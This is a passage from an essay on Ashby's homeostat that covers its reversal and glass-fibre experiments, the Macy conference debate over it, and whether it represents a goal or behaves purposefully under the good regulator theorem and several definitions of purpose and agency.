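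In the simplest run, one unit acted only on itself, through its uniselector. It was stable at the start, so when Ashby pushed the magnet aside, it came back. He then reversed the connection between the unit's output and its input, so that a deflection to one side now pushed the magnet further to that side. When the magnet passed the critical state, the uniselector moved to a new setting. This first new setting happened to make the unit stable again. The magnet returned to the centre, and it came back when Ashby pushed it.

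Then he reversed the connection a second time. Another runaway followed, and this time three settings failed before the fourth worked. Neither result is surprising if half the positions have the right sign, because one search in two would then succeed at the first setting and one in eight would need at least four. The second reversal had restored the original connection, so the setting from the beginning of the run would have worked again. But the uniselector had moved past it and could return only by stepping forward through its other positions.

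The second run used two units, each acting on the other. Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, and a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. At first, an upward stroke of magnet 2 on the trace produced an upward stroke of magnet 1. Ashby then reversed the hand-controlled connection. Both magnets passed their limits, and the uniselector's first new setting restored stability. An upward stroke of magnet 2 now produced a downward stroke of magnet 1, because the uniselector had reversed its own connection, which compensated for Ashby's reversal. He repeated the procedure, and this time the machine needed three changes to compensate.

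A third run extended this to a ring of three units, in which 1 acted on 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 1. The effect of 3 on 1 was permanently negative, so when magnet 3 moved one way, it pushed magnet 1 the other way. Ashby controlled the effect of 2 on 3, and a uniselector controlled the effect of 1 on 2. In each test, Ashby forced magnet 1 downward to see whether the push that came back round the ring opposed that movement.

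| Stage | Magnet 1 | Magnet 2 | Magnet 3 | Push returning to magnet 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reversal | down | down | down | up: stable |
| After Ashby reversed 2 on 3 | down | down | up | down: runaway |
| After the uniselector search | down | up | down | up: stable |

The machine compensated for the reversed connection by changing a different one. No part of it detected which connection Ashby had reversed, or even that he had reversed one, because the relay responded only to a magnet's deflection. The engine-driver faces a larger version of this problem, since the right movement of his elbow depends on which side of the cab he is standing on. In the ring, the right effect of unit 1 on unit 2 depended on the connection between units 2 and 3, and the search found that effect without a separate rule for each case.

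The task was easier than the traces make it look, however. A uniselector controlled only one connection in the ring, so the only possible repair was a change to that connection, and the search mostly had to choose between two signs. None of these runs had all four units searching together, so none searched the 390,625 combinations. Ashby also did not report how long the machine took on average or how often it failed.

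Reversing one of the homeostat's connections is like connecting the automatic pilot's ailerons backwards. Ashby thought that the homeostat, given a gyroscope to sense the roll, could in principle level such a plane, though he admitted that it was not well suited to the job. In the one-unit run, the machine went through three bad settings after the second reversal. At two or three seconds each, these would have left the plane on unsuitable connections for six to nine seconds.

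### A glass fibre between two magnets

In the reversal runs, Ashby disturbed the machine through controls he had designed into it. He also tried complications that nobody had thought of while it was being built. In one, he connected three units, checked that they were stable, and then joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre so that they could only move together.

The fibre made the system unstable. The uniselectors moved, and the machine settled in a new field, where it remained stable when given the usual test push. When Ashby gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the fibre in place.

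Two units are enough to show how this can happen. Suppose each has a self-feedback of −0.5, unit 2 acts on unit 1 with strength 2, and unit 1 acts on unit 2 with strength −0.5. The trace is −1 and the determinant is 1.25, so the pair is stable. A rigid fibre now forces $x_1$ and $x_2$ to have the same value $x$, and the friction on both magnets has to balance the sum of all the turning forces:

$$2\frac{dx}{dt}=(-0.5+2-0.5-0.5)\,x=0.5\,x .$$

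Any deflection grows, and a search begins. Suppose it ends with both cross-connections at −0.8. Then

$$2\frac{dx}{dt}=(-0.5-0.8-0.8-0.5)\,x=-2.6\,x ,$$

and the joined magnets return to the centre. If Ashby lifts the fibre, the magnets can move apart again, and the difference between them obeys

$$\frac{d(x_1-x_2)}{dt}=0.3\,(x_1-x_2).$$

Even a tiny difference now grows until a magnet reaches its limit. The settings had never been tested against that kind of movement because the fibre had prevented it.

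Ashby concluded from this run that an ultrastable system settles into a field that is stable under the conditions that actually hold, even if they are unusual or nobody has listed them. Any real system depends on countless conditions that people take for granted. A physicist assumes that the weights in an experiment carry no electric charge, for example, and a physiologist assumes that the tissue contains no unusual drug. When conditions are unusual, an ultrastable system will arrive at unusual settings that compensate for them.

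This is also the best argument for having built a real machine. *The Action of the Brain* (Greif 2018) contrasts Turing's interest in formal simulation with Ashby's in working models, and argues that the best evidence for Ashby's model was that it could function in real and variable surroundings. Ashby could attach a glass fibre to the homeostat, whereas a program on the ACE would have contained one only if somebody had written it into the equations. Turing's point still holds, since anyone who knows about the fibre can simulate it, as the two equations above do on a small scale.

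The run also shows a weakness, since a terminal field can depend completely on a temporary feature of the surroundings. Neither the machine nor an observer who only pushes the magnets can detect this until the feature disappears. After the fibre was attached, Ashby tested the machine with a push, which it corrected, but this test could not have revealed that its stability depended on the fibre.

### The homeostat before the cyberneticists

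Ashby presented the homeostat in March 1952 at the ninth Macy conference in New York, one of a series of meetings where the founders of cybernetics discussed each other's work. Malapi-Nelson (2015), in *Merging the Natural with the Artificial*, reconstructs the discussion from the published proceedings and from Ashby's diary.

Ashby told the meeting that a magnet's central position counted, arbitrarily, as the optimum, and that 45 degrees on either side was the "lethal" state that the brain must avoid. This comparison is looser than the one in his book, where an animal's critical states must come before the fatal ones. It also obscures the fact that, unlike an animal in a lethal state, the homeostat was not harmed when a magnet passed 45 degrees. A magnet could stay beyond the limit through any number of bad settings and still return to the centre when a good one came up, so the runs could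 not test whether an animal would survive its own search.

The engineer Julian Bigelow said the homeostat "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson did not think that invertebrates behave in this way. He gave the example of an ant looking for sugar on a table, whose searching did not seem to him comparable with what the machine did. Ashby answered that observers had repeatedly described random trying in difficult situations, from single-celled animals upwards. The physician Henry Quastler suggested that Ashby surely did not think random searching was the only way for an organism to reach a favourable condition, but Ashby said he knew of no other.

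Malapi-Nelson suspects that the critics were still attached to the idea that living things are special. That may be true of some of them, but it does not answer Hutchinson's objection, which was about how ants move. He could accept that animals are machines and still deny that they work like the homeostat.

The traces show that a device made of ordinary parts, with a random table and a relay that responds only to large deflections, can restore its own stability after a change its designer did not prepare it for. Before March 1948, someone could reasonably have suspected that the theory left out a condition that no real machine would meet. The traces cannot show that a brain works this way, because other mechanisms could produce the same recovery. For example, a unit that sensed a runaway and reversed its own connection would also have brought the magnet back after each of Ashby's reversals,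 without random numbers.

The two mechanisms differ in their failed trials. The reversing unit would need one change every time, while the homeostat needed one on the first occasion and four on the second. In a blind search, later failures are also no closer to success, on average, than earlier ones. An experimenter can look for this pattern in an animal by recording its mistakes as well as its final behaviour.

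## Is a goal represented anywhere in the homeostat?

When a run of the homeostat succeeded, the magnets returned to the centre, and Ashby wrote that the machine "sought central positions". That phrase describes the machine's behaviour but doesn't settle whether it represented a goal. A machine represents its goal if some internal state stands for the outcome sought and the machine uses that state to select its actions.

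A thermostat with a dial is a simple case. Suppose it controls a heater and a cooler, and the dial is set to 20°C. The heater runs when the reading is 17°C, three degrees below the set point, and the cooler runs when it is 23°C, three degrees above. The sign of the difference between the reading and the set point determines which one runs. The set point is a separate part that a householder can move without changing anything else.

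### Where the goal might be

If the homeostat represents a goal, the plausible places to look for it are the relay's threshold, the magnet's central position, the uniselector's current setting, and the circuit as a whole.

If the relay closed at 30 degrees instead of 45, the machine would keep its magnets within 30 degrees, so the threshold does fix what counts as success. But it works like the rating of a fuse, which sets the current at which the fuse melts and plays no part in selecting what happens next. The relay likewise determines when the wiring changes, but not what it changes to. A magnet 50 degrees to the left moves the uniselector to the same next position as a magnet 50 degrees to the right.

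Even a signed error would not determine which way the uniselector should move. A single unit obeying $dx/dt=ax$ is stable only if $a$ is negative, whichever side the magnet is on. To move in the right direction, the uniselector would need a signal showing whether the deflection was growing and a built-in rule that lowering $a$ reduces the growth, but it has neither.

The central position looks more like a set point, because the inner loop makes signed corrections once the field is stable. With $a=-0.5$, a magnet 10 degrees to either side moves back toward the center at 5 degrees per unit of time. The output current carries the size and direction of the deviation, as the thermostat's error does. If Ashby had adjusted the valve so that this current was zero at 10 degrees to the right, the equation would have been $dx/dt=a(x-10)$, and a stable unit would have settled there.

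However, the current is also zero at the centre in a bad field. With $a=+0.5$, it drives the magnet away from the centre, so whether the current works as an error signal depends on the setting that the search happens to find. The search does not select for the centre either, since the relay would keep a field in which a magnet swung forever between 30 degrees left and right. The centre is a set point only in the sense that the current is zero there, and no separate part represents it.

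The uniselector's setting affects what the magnets do, but it cannot represent the goal, because the two can change independently. When Ashby reversed a connection, the machine ended up with a new setting but the same goal. If he had tightened the relay from 45 degrees to 30 while the magnets were at rest, the goal would have changed but the setting would have stayed the same.

That leaves the whole circuit, which does tend to bring the magnets within their limits. But if that tendency is enough to represent a goal, the word "represent" adds nothing to the description of the behaviour. In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, the philosopher William Ramsey asked anyone who calls a structure a representation to show that it functions as one, and not just as one cause among others. If the whole circuit is the representation, no part is left to use it. The homeostat's behaviour alone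 may still be enough to give it a purpose, but that is a separate question.

Tim van Gelder, another philosopher, made a similar case in 1995 about Watt's governor. A device could control a steam engine by measuring its speed, comparing this with the desired speed and calculating how far to move the valve. Watt's spinning weights control the engine without any of those steps. The angle of their arms and the engine's speed affect each other continuously, and van Gelder argued that "representation" is the wrong word for that relationship. William Bechtel replied in 1998 that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve.

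Even if Bechtel is right, the angle represents only the engine's actual speed. Nothing in the governor represents the speed the engineer wants. The weights, the arms and the linkage together set that speed. Similarly, the homeostat's output current could plausibly represent where the magnet is, but it does not also represent where the magnet should be.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) calls a goal explicit if someone designs a system's decisions to achieve it, and implicit if an observer infers it from past decisions. By this definition, staying within the 45-degree limit is an explicit goal, because Ashby designed the machine to do so. A goal can therefore be explicit in this sense without being represented in the machine.

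### Changing the goal from outside

Ashby saw no difficulty in a system having one goal at one time and another later. In his example, an ultrastable system $U$ has critical states at 0 and 10, so it keeps only fields that hold its variables between those values. It acts on an outside quantity $a$, and a sensor sends back the signal $u=5a-20$. Then

$$0\le 5a-20\le 10\quad\text{means}\quad 4\le a\le 6,$$

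and $U$ holds $a$ within one unit of 5. If someone replaces the sensor with one that sends $5a+5$, the same limits give $-1\le a\le 1$, and $U$ holds $a$ within one unit of 0. For a signal $5a+b$ the range is

$$-\frac{b}{5}\le a\le 2-\frac{b}{5},$$

so $b$ alone determines where the target lies.

The limits inside $U$ stay the same throughout, and even its settings may not have to change. Suppose its current field gives $da/dt=-(u-5)$, so the signal settles at 5. With the original sensor, $a$ rests at 5. If $b$ rises slowly from −20 to 5, the same field brings $a$ down to 0 without any search. If $b$ makes the same change all at once, the signal jumps from 5 to 30, the step-functions start to change, and $U$ may discard a field that would have worked.

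The limits and the sensor jointly fix the goal of holding $a$ near 5, so the goal is not located in $U$. A parameter can also select a goal without describing it. Ashby imagined a mobile system that seeks bright places. With a red filter in the path of the light, it would seek red places and avoid green ones, and with a green filter it would do the opposite. He thought that sex hormones could work in much the same way. Changing a hormone from one level to another could switch a mammal between two complicated patterns of behaviour, because the complexity is in the nervous system.

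This argument does not prove that $U$ lacks a represented goal, because it also applies to a thermostat, which has a set point. A thermostat set to 20°C will hold the room at 25°C if its thermometer reads five degrees low, but someone can still compare the room with the set point and see that something has gone wrong. $U$ has no such reference value for $a$, so holding $a$ near 5 is no more a mistake than holding it near 0.

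### Do the settings represent the surroundings?

The uniselector's setting is a better candidate for representing the environment than a goal. In Ashby's ring of three units, the uniselector controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and Ashby controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 3. The ring could be stable only if these two effects had the same sign. Anyone who knows that the ring has settled can therefore read the sign of Ashby's connection, which is one bit of information, from the uniselector. Ashby wrote that the settings in the glass-fibre run "took notice of" the fibre.

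Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, do this kind of counting for a much larger class of systems. They consider an environment with $n$ states and $m$ possible actions in each, and assume nothing is known about it beforehand. There are $m^n$ policies that fix one action for each state. For any reward that is not the same in every state, each of these policies is best in an equal share of the possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore gives $n\log m$ bits of information about the environment, or four bits for four states and two actions.

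Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form this information takes. A key also carries information about its lock, because a locksmith can work out the lock's shape from the key, but the key opens the lock just by fitting it.

Besides carrying information, the setting has other features that support calling it a representation. It persists, it controls behaviour, and the search kept it because it suited the surroundings. It can also be out of date. After Ashby reversed a connection, the setting still suited the old wiring, so the magnets swung away from their central positions until the machine replaced the setting. This looks a good deal like correcting a mistaken belief.

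*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats internal models as a continuum that includes those of bacteria, which turn in a random new direction more often when conditions get worse. If such a bacterium has a model, it would be hard to deny that the homeostat has one too. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that regulation is enough for consciousness but accepts that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense".

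By this lenient standard, the uniselector's setting represents how the other units are connected, but it does not represent a goal.

### The good regulator theorem

Ashby later argued that a regulator must model the system it regulates. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) offered a proof and concluded that the brain must model its environment.

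Their theorem concerns a system that produces events $S$, a regulator that produces actions $R$, and outcomes $Z$ that depend on both. They measure success by the entropy of the outcomes,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_k p(z_k)\log_2 p(z_k),$$

which is low when the outcomes are nearly always the same. An optimal regulator makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible.

A regulator that sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another for the same event is not optimal, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore produces only one outcome for each event. If several actions lead to that outcome, the simplest regulator always takes the same one. Its action is then a function of the event, $R=h(S)$, which is all that "model" means in the theorem.

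The proof assumes that event probabilities are fixed, that the event and the action completely determine the outcome, and that the regulator's action can depend on the exact event. For convenience, it also assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The conclusion covers only the simplest optimal regulators.

The ring of three units shows that this has little to do with goals. Suppose the sign of Ashby's connection is equally likely to be positive or negative, and a regulator that can detect that sign sets the sign of unit 1's effect on unit 2.

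| Regulator's choice of sign | Outcome | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ashby's | always stable | 0 |
| Opposite to Ashby's | always a runaway | 0 |
| Same nine times in ten | stable 90 per cent of the time | 0.47 |
| Always positive | stable half the time | 1 |

Conant and Ashby begin with a set of good outcomes, but their proof does not use it. Under their entropy test, a regulator that always causes a runaway scores as well as one that always prevents it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F and meets the test perfectly. Whatever the theorem proves about models, it cannot show that a regulator represents a goal.

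The good regulator theorem proves little about models either. If a positive sign had kept the ring stable whatever Ashby did, a connection fixed permanently at positive would have counted as a model of his connection. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copied its input to its output could also count. The theorem shows that a regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state of the system and then acted on it, but not that any such process happens inside the regulator.

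Even Conant and Ashby's modest result does not apply to the homeostat, because the homeostat's setting is not a function of its surroundings. In the one-unit run, Ashby's second reversal restored the original connection, but the uniselector stopped at a different position from where it had started. The same surroundings went with two different settings, both stable. Conant and Ashby call optimal regulators that are not models "unnecessarily complex", and their theorem does not cover them. The homeostat was also not optimal, since it went through runaways before it found a good setting.

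Conant and Ashby also considered regulators that act only after an error inferior. Warming a cow's blood only after it has cooled lets its temperature vary. The cow does better because its skin senses cold air and its body produces more heat before the blood cools. The uniselector always acts only after an error. A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* objects that a room thermostat also lies outside the theorem, although it regulates temperature well without modelling anything.

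Control engineers have a more rigorous result, the internal model principle. Ruffini (2025) explains in *The Algorithmic Regulator* that a linear controller can cancel a class of disturbances perfectly and robustly only if it contains a copy of the process that generates them. The homeostat does not cancel even a steady push. If one unit obeys $dx/dt=-0.5x+5$, where the 5 is the push, its magnet comes to rest 10 degrees off centre. The principle therefore gives no reason to expect the homeostat to contain a model.

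### When a regulator does need a model

Wentworth gives four conditions that together force a regulator to contain a model. It must make optimal decisions, and it must receive information in stages and store some of it. There must be pressure to store no more than it needs, and the later information must be able to select among many different tasks. Because the task is not known in advance, the regulator has to keep everything that could matter to any possible task, which amounts to the probability of each possible state of the system. The homeostat stores a setting but has only one task, so it does not meet the fourth condition.

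Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that receive a goal as an input. When such an agent chooses between two incompatible goals, its choice reveals which one is more likely to succeed. Enough of these choices reveal how the agent's actions change the environment, provided it is competent at many goals with several steps. The choices reveal nothing useful if it is competent only at goals for the very next step. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends the result to agents that do well on average and to partly hidden environments. He also finds that one-step goals do not require an accurate model, since a constant action may be enough. Neither result applies to the homeostat, because it cannot receive a goal in this way and never chooses between plans.

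*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) is closer to the homeostat's situation. It covers what an agent's memory must contain when a hidden factor changes how the environment behaves and the agent has to infer that factor from experience. In the ring, the hidden factor was the sign of Ashby's connection, and the uniselector only had to retain a sign that worked.

One modern version of the theorem does apply to the homeostat. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) let an observer choose a set of good states, which for the homeostat could be those with every magnet within 45 degrees. A regulator is good if some of these states form a group that the whole system never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the regulator, the observer lists the environment states that occur with it in this group and treats the list as the regulator's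 belief. They prove that such beliefs always change consistently as new signals arrive. In a settled ring, a uniselector with a negative sign would count as believing that Ashby's connection is negative.

The theorem covers every good regulator because it requires so little of a belief. Virgo and colleagues point out that even a doorstop qualifies, with one internal state and a belief that never changes. The settled homeostat is similar, because its uniselectors never move while the machine stays among the good states, and so its belief about the wiring never changes. The whole search therefore lies outside the theorem unless the observer chooses a larger set of good states. Virgo and colleagues state that the observer supplies this set, so their theorem does not place a goal inside the machine.

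Ruffini's definition of a model doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. A regulator contains a model of the world if knowing the regulator shortens the shortest possible description of the world. But the definition disregards small differences in length, and the single bit in the ring is too small to count. His measure of success doesn't involve a goal either. Any regulator that makes the output simpler scores well, so a magnet stuck at 80 degrees would do as well as one at rest in the centre.

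The homeostat's goal is built into the machine but not represented in it. The relay and the zero of the output current determine which states last, and no part of the machine uses a description of those states to reach them. A machine with such a description and a model of how the magnets respond could predict the result of each setting and reject the bad ones without trying them. The homeostat could reject a setting only by running it for two or three seconds with a magnet out of bounds.

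## Does the homeostat meet definitions of purposeful behaviour?

A machine without a represented goal may behave purposefully, because many definitions of purpose depend only on what a system does. Four systems are useful for testing such definitions: a pendulum pushed aside, a thermostat, the homeostat after Ashby has reversed one of its connections, and a kitten learning to sit at a comfortable distance from a fire. Almost everyone would say the kitten has a purpose and the pendulum doesn't. A good definition should be consistent with both judgements and provide a reason for counting the thermostat and the homeostat as purposeful or not.

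### Purpose as the correction of error

Cybernetics began with a definition of purposeful behaviour in Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). Arturo Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist, and Julian Bigelow was the engineer who later questioned Ashby at the Macy conference. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

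They studied an object from outside, by its inputs and outputs, and deliberately ignored its internal structure. They then divided behaviour in three steps:

1. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a ball.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to another object or event.
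3. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the difference between the object's present state and the goal determines what it does next.

A torpedo that homes in on its target passes all three tests. A clock fails the second because its orderly movement does not lead to a final condition. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over before any signal from the fly could correct it.

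The tests Rosenblueth and colleagues propose are easy to apply to a pendulum and a thermostat, though they mention neither. The pendulum fails at the first step because the energy of its swing comes from the push. The thermostat passes because its heater has its own energy supply, and the difference between the room temperature and the set point switches it on and off. The kitten passes too. Rosenblueth and colleagues use a cat as their example of prediction, because a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be.

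The homeostat clearly meets the definition in "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" while it is at rest, but only on a generous reading while it is searching for a new field. It is active, because its power supply drives the output currents. Once it has settled, its feedback is negative, because each current pushes a displaced magnet back towards the centre. Just after Ashby reverses a connection, however, the feedback is positive and drives the magnets outward. The paper's definition excludes positive feedback because it adds to a deviation instead of correcting it. The second loop responds to error, but it does not direct the search.

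One of their own examples supports the generous reading. When a patient with damage to the cerebellum lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. They compared this to a machine whose feedback has too little damping and becomes positive at some frequencies. They also described the patient as having a purpose that the movement fails to fulfil. If so, a system can keep its purpose while its feedback temporarily makes things worse, and the evidence for that purpose must come from something other than the feedback at that moment. For humans, their answer was that people select a purpose and leave the muscles to carry it out, which they called a physiological fact and not a matter of interpretation. But this fact concerns what happens inside a person, which their method was supposed to exclude.

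### Taylor's torpedo on a rope

The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) attacked the definition seven years later in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. He pointed out that if behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, a still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He also proposed a counterexample, described by Malapi-Nelson, in which a ship pulls a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo ends up hitting the ship, and if a wave knocks it off course, the rope pulls it back. It seems to meet the definition, yet nobody would say that it is trying to reach the ship.

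The 1943 tests do exclude this torpedo, because the ship supplies all the energy and the torpedo's behaviour is therefore passive. But this is a weak defence, because the torpedo would count as active if the winch were moved into it from the ship, so that it reeled itself in along the same rope. It would still follow the same path for the same reason, so moving the winch should not give it a purpose if it had none before.

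Rosenblueth and Wiener replied to Taylor in the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that he objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They treated some of his objections as merely verbal. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, quotes their best example, a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls were driving it instead of a human.

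What is at the wheel makes very little difference to the man on the road, who can predict that the car will turn when he turns. Taylor thought it still mattered, because he took purpose to require a desire for some result and a belief, perhaps unconscious, that the behaviour will bring it about. On that view, neither the thermostat nor the homeostat behaves purposefully, but the kitten does if kittens have beliefs. The two sides disagreed about whether purpose is a pattern in behaviour or a mental cause of it, and no experiment on the car could settle that.

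Another difficulty is that people and animals often pursue things that do not exist. In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler gave the example of a cat crouching in front of an empty mouse hole. If purposeful behaviour requires a relation to another object, the cat's behaviour does not qualify, since there is no mouse for it to relate to or get signals from. The homeostat handles this difficulty surprisingly well, because its search needs only a test for failure and can continue when there is no stable setting to find.

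### Ashby's pendulum

Ashby listed the 1943 paper among his references, but his standard for purposeful behaviour was much less demanding. In *Design for a Brain*, he argued that every stable system matches its response to the disturbance. A pendulum pushed to one side, for example, develops a force towards the other. A mediaeval scientist would have said that it "seeks the centre", and Ashby saw no harm in the phrase as long as nothing metaphysical was added to it. In the same way, a thermostat's temperature follows its dial, and a radar-controlled searchlight follows a swerving aircraft.

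Ashby also considered behaviour that looks like foresight. Suppose a bar stops a stable system from returning directly to its resting state. One of its variables first moves past its resting value, then waits while another changes, and only then comes back. Someone who thought the system was alive might call it clever for going round the bar. Ashby thought it reasonable to say both that the system blindly obeys its own laws and that it shows a rudimentary skill in getting back.

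This is a good argument against anyone who thinks that returning to a goal requires a vital force. As a definition of purpose, though, it lets in far too much. Take any smooth system of one variable, $dx/dt=f(x)$, that is stable around a resting state $x^*$ in the usual way, with $f'(x^*)$ negative. Close to that state,

$$\frac{dx}{dt}\approx f'(x^*)\,(x-x^*),$$

so the rate of change is proportional to the deviation and has the opposite sign. Control by error then follows from stability and cannot be an extra property that only some stable systems have. A cup of coffee cools towards room temperature by this equation. If the room gets colder, the coffee follows it down, just as the thermostat's temperature follows the dial.

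There is a difference between the coffee and a thermostat, but it shows up only when something else changes. Let $T$ be the temperature of a heated bath, $E$ the temperature of the room and $S$ the dial setting, and suppose that the heater works harder the further $T$ falls below $S$:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-c\,(T-E)+g\,(S-T),\qquad\text{so at rest}\qquad T=\frac{cE+gS}{c+g}.$$

If $g$ is nine times $c$, a 10-degree drop in room temperature cools the bath by 1 degree and the coffee, which has no heater, by the full 10. The bath stays warm because the heater supplies more heat as more leaks out. Ashby leaves this compensation out of his remark about the pendulum, but the more careful definitions of the next decade depend on it.

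### Parts that compensate for each other

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), which Ashby also listed as a reference, Gerd Sommerhoff called such compensation directive correlation. In his definition, an earlier event affects both a response and some condition in the environment, and these together produce an outcome. The response and condition are directively correlated if, had the earlier event been different within some range, both would have been different in ways that still produced the outcome. For the bath, the earlier event is a change in the weather, the condition is the heat lost, the response is the heat supplied, and the outcome is a warm bath.

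The response and the condition must also be independent, meaning that any value of one could in principle occur with any value of the other. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel relied on the same requirement in a similar account in *The Structure of Science* (1961). It excludes the pendulum because gravity fixes the restoring force for each angle, which leaves nothing for a correlation to explain. A heater, by contrast, could run at any temperature, for example if it were badly wired.

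The homeostat satisfies this definition in two ways. First, once it has settled, the currents offset pushes on the magnets. The second and more interesting correlation is between the connections. In the ring of three units, the earlier event was Ashby's decision to reverse the effect of unit 2 on unit 3. The environmental condition was the sign of that effect, and the response was the sign in the uniselector. The ring is stable only when the two signs match. Nothing in the wiring forces them to match, yet they end up matching whichever sign Ashby chooses, so the correlation is real. It is weaker than the bath's because it holds only after the search has finished, but Sommerhoff allowed correlations over long periods so that his definition would cover learning and evolution.

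Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher, put more weight on plasticity, a system's ability to reach the same end by different routes under a wide range of conditions. He thought that plastic behaviour deserves a teleological explanation. Nagel later paired plasticity with persistence, meaning that the system keeps heading for the end when something interferes. In William James's classic illustration from 1890, iron filings fly towards a magnet but press for ever against a card placed in between, whereas Romeo, separated from Juliet by a wall, climbs it or finds another way round.

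Going round obstacles is still not enough to make behaviour purposeful, because rivers do it. After a landslide blocks a valley, the water rises until it flows over or around the rubble, then carries on to the sea. The river is plastic and persistent, and its water could in principle be at any height, whatever the height of the rubble. A definition that excludes rivers therefore needs a further condition.

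### Keeping the end when the means are reversed

Ultrastability is one candidate. A controller with fixed connections may handle a very wide range of disturbances, but only disturbances to its variables. The homeostat also became stable again after Ashby reversed one of its connections, so that the connection increased errors it had previously corrected. Its magnets still settled where they would have before the reversal.

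A thermostat cannot adapt when the effect of its action is reversed. If someone rewires its heater to cool the room, the thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, and leaves it on as the room gets colder. The pendulum and the river have no alternative to gravity. The kitten can adapt to such a reversal, at least in simple cases. If moving towards the fire began to make it colder, it would presumably learn to move away to get warm.

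Wiener knew little about Ashby when the first edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared (Wiener, 1950), but he added a discussion of Ashby's work to the second edition in 1954. He praised Ashby's idea of an "unpurposeful random mechanism which seeks for its own purpose through a process of learning", ranked it among the great philosophical contributions of the time, and expected it to be useful in automation. Earlier in the same chapter, however, he had warned that words like "life", "purpose" and "soul" are too crude for exact scientific thinking. His praise is better read as a claim about how behaviour that looks purposeful can come from parts that have no purpose than as a claim that the homeostat had one.

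The homeostat can compensate for a reversed connection only because the relay that tests for success still works. If Ashby had rewired that relay to close whenever a magnet was inside its limits, the machine would have discarded its good fields and kept the bad ones, with no way to correct the error. Its advantage over the river also depends on which variables an observer lists. If the list includes the uniselectors, the machine follows a single fixed rule, as water does when it runs downhill.

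### Whether a goal helps to predict the machine

An observer who takes what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance assumes that a system has certain aims, believes what it ought to believe given its situation, and acts sensibly. If these assumptions reliably predict the system's behaviour, and other methods would be much more laborious, then for Dennett the system has those aims in the only sense that matters, and there is no need to search for a special mechanism.

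The stance adds nothing for the pendulum, whose equation is short and more exact, and saves a little effort for the thermostat. Anyone who assumes that the homeostat "wants" its magnets near the centre will correctly predict that they come back after a reversal, without knowing any of the sixteen connections or the table of random numbers. But the same assumption wrongly predicts how the machine brings them back. A sensible agent whose original connection had been restored would return to the setting that worked before, whereas the homeostat stopped at a different one. For the kitten, the stance predicts both the outcome and much of the behaviour that leads to it.

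*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number. Roughly, the measure is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. In the ring, a guess about the uniselector's sign is right half the time. Once the machine has settled, the assumption that it aims at stability gives the right sign every time, a gain of

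$$\log_2 1-\log_2\tfrac12=1\ \text{bit}.$$

During the search, the gain is zero if each new setting is equally likely to have either sign. A switch stuck at positive would also score one bit, as long as Ashby left his connection unchanged. A measure based only on the choices a system makes cannot distinguish a machine that found the right sign from one that happened to have it.

### Whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects

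Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, wanted a definition that excludes such accidents, like a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. They list Ashby among the cyberneticists who had described agents as adapting to achieve an objective, and acknowledge that their own definition may elaborate on that view.

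They apply the definition to a thermostat whose heater has been changed so that it cools the room. The thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, the process that trains a machine-learning system is an agent, but the finished system usually is not, because its policy no longer changes.

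They do not apply the criterion to the homeostat, but Ashby's reversal runs were almost exactly the experiment needed to test it. In the ring, unit 1 acts by pushing on unit 2, and its policy is the sign and strength held in the uniselector. The connection that Ashby reversed determines how that push affects the rest of the ring. When he reversed it, the same action had the opposite effect, and after a search the uniselector held the opposite sign. The homeostat adapted where the thermostat would not, so by the informal definition it is an agent. Its uniselectors make some of the changes that a thermostat's designers would have to make. If Ashby had switched the machine to its hand controls, it would have been no more of an agent than the thermostat, unless the system were taken to include Ashby.

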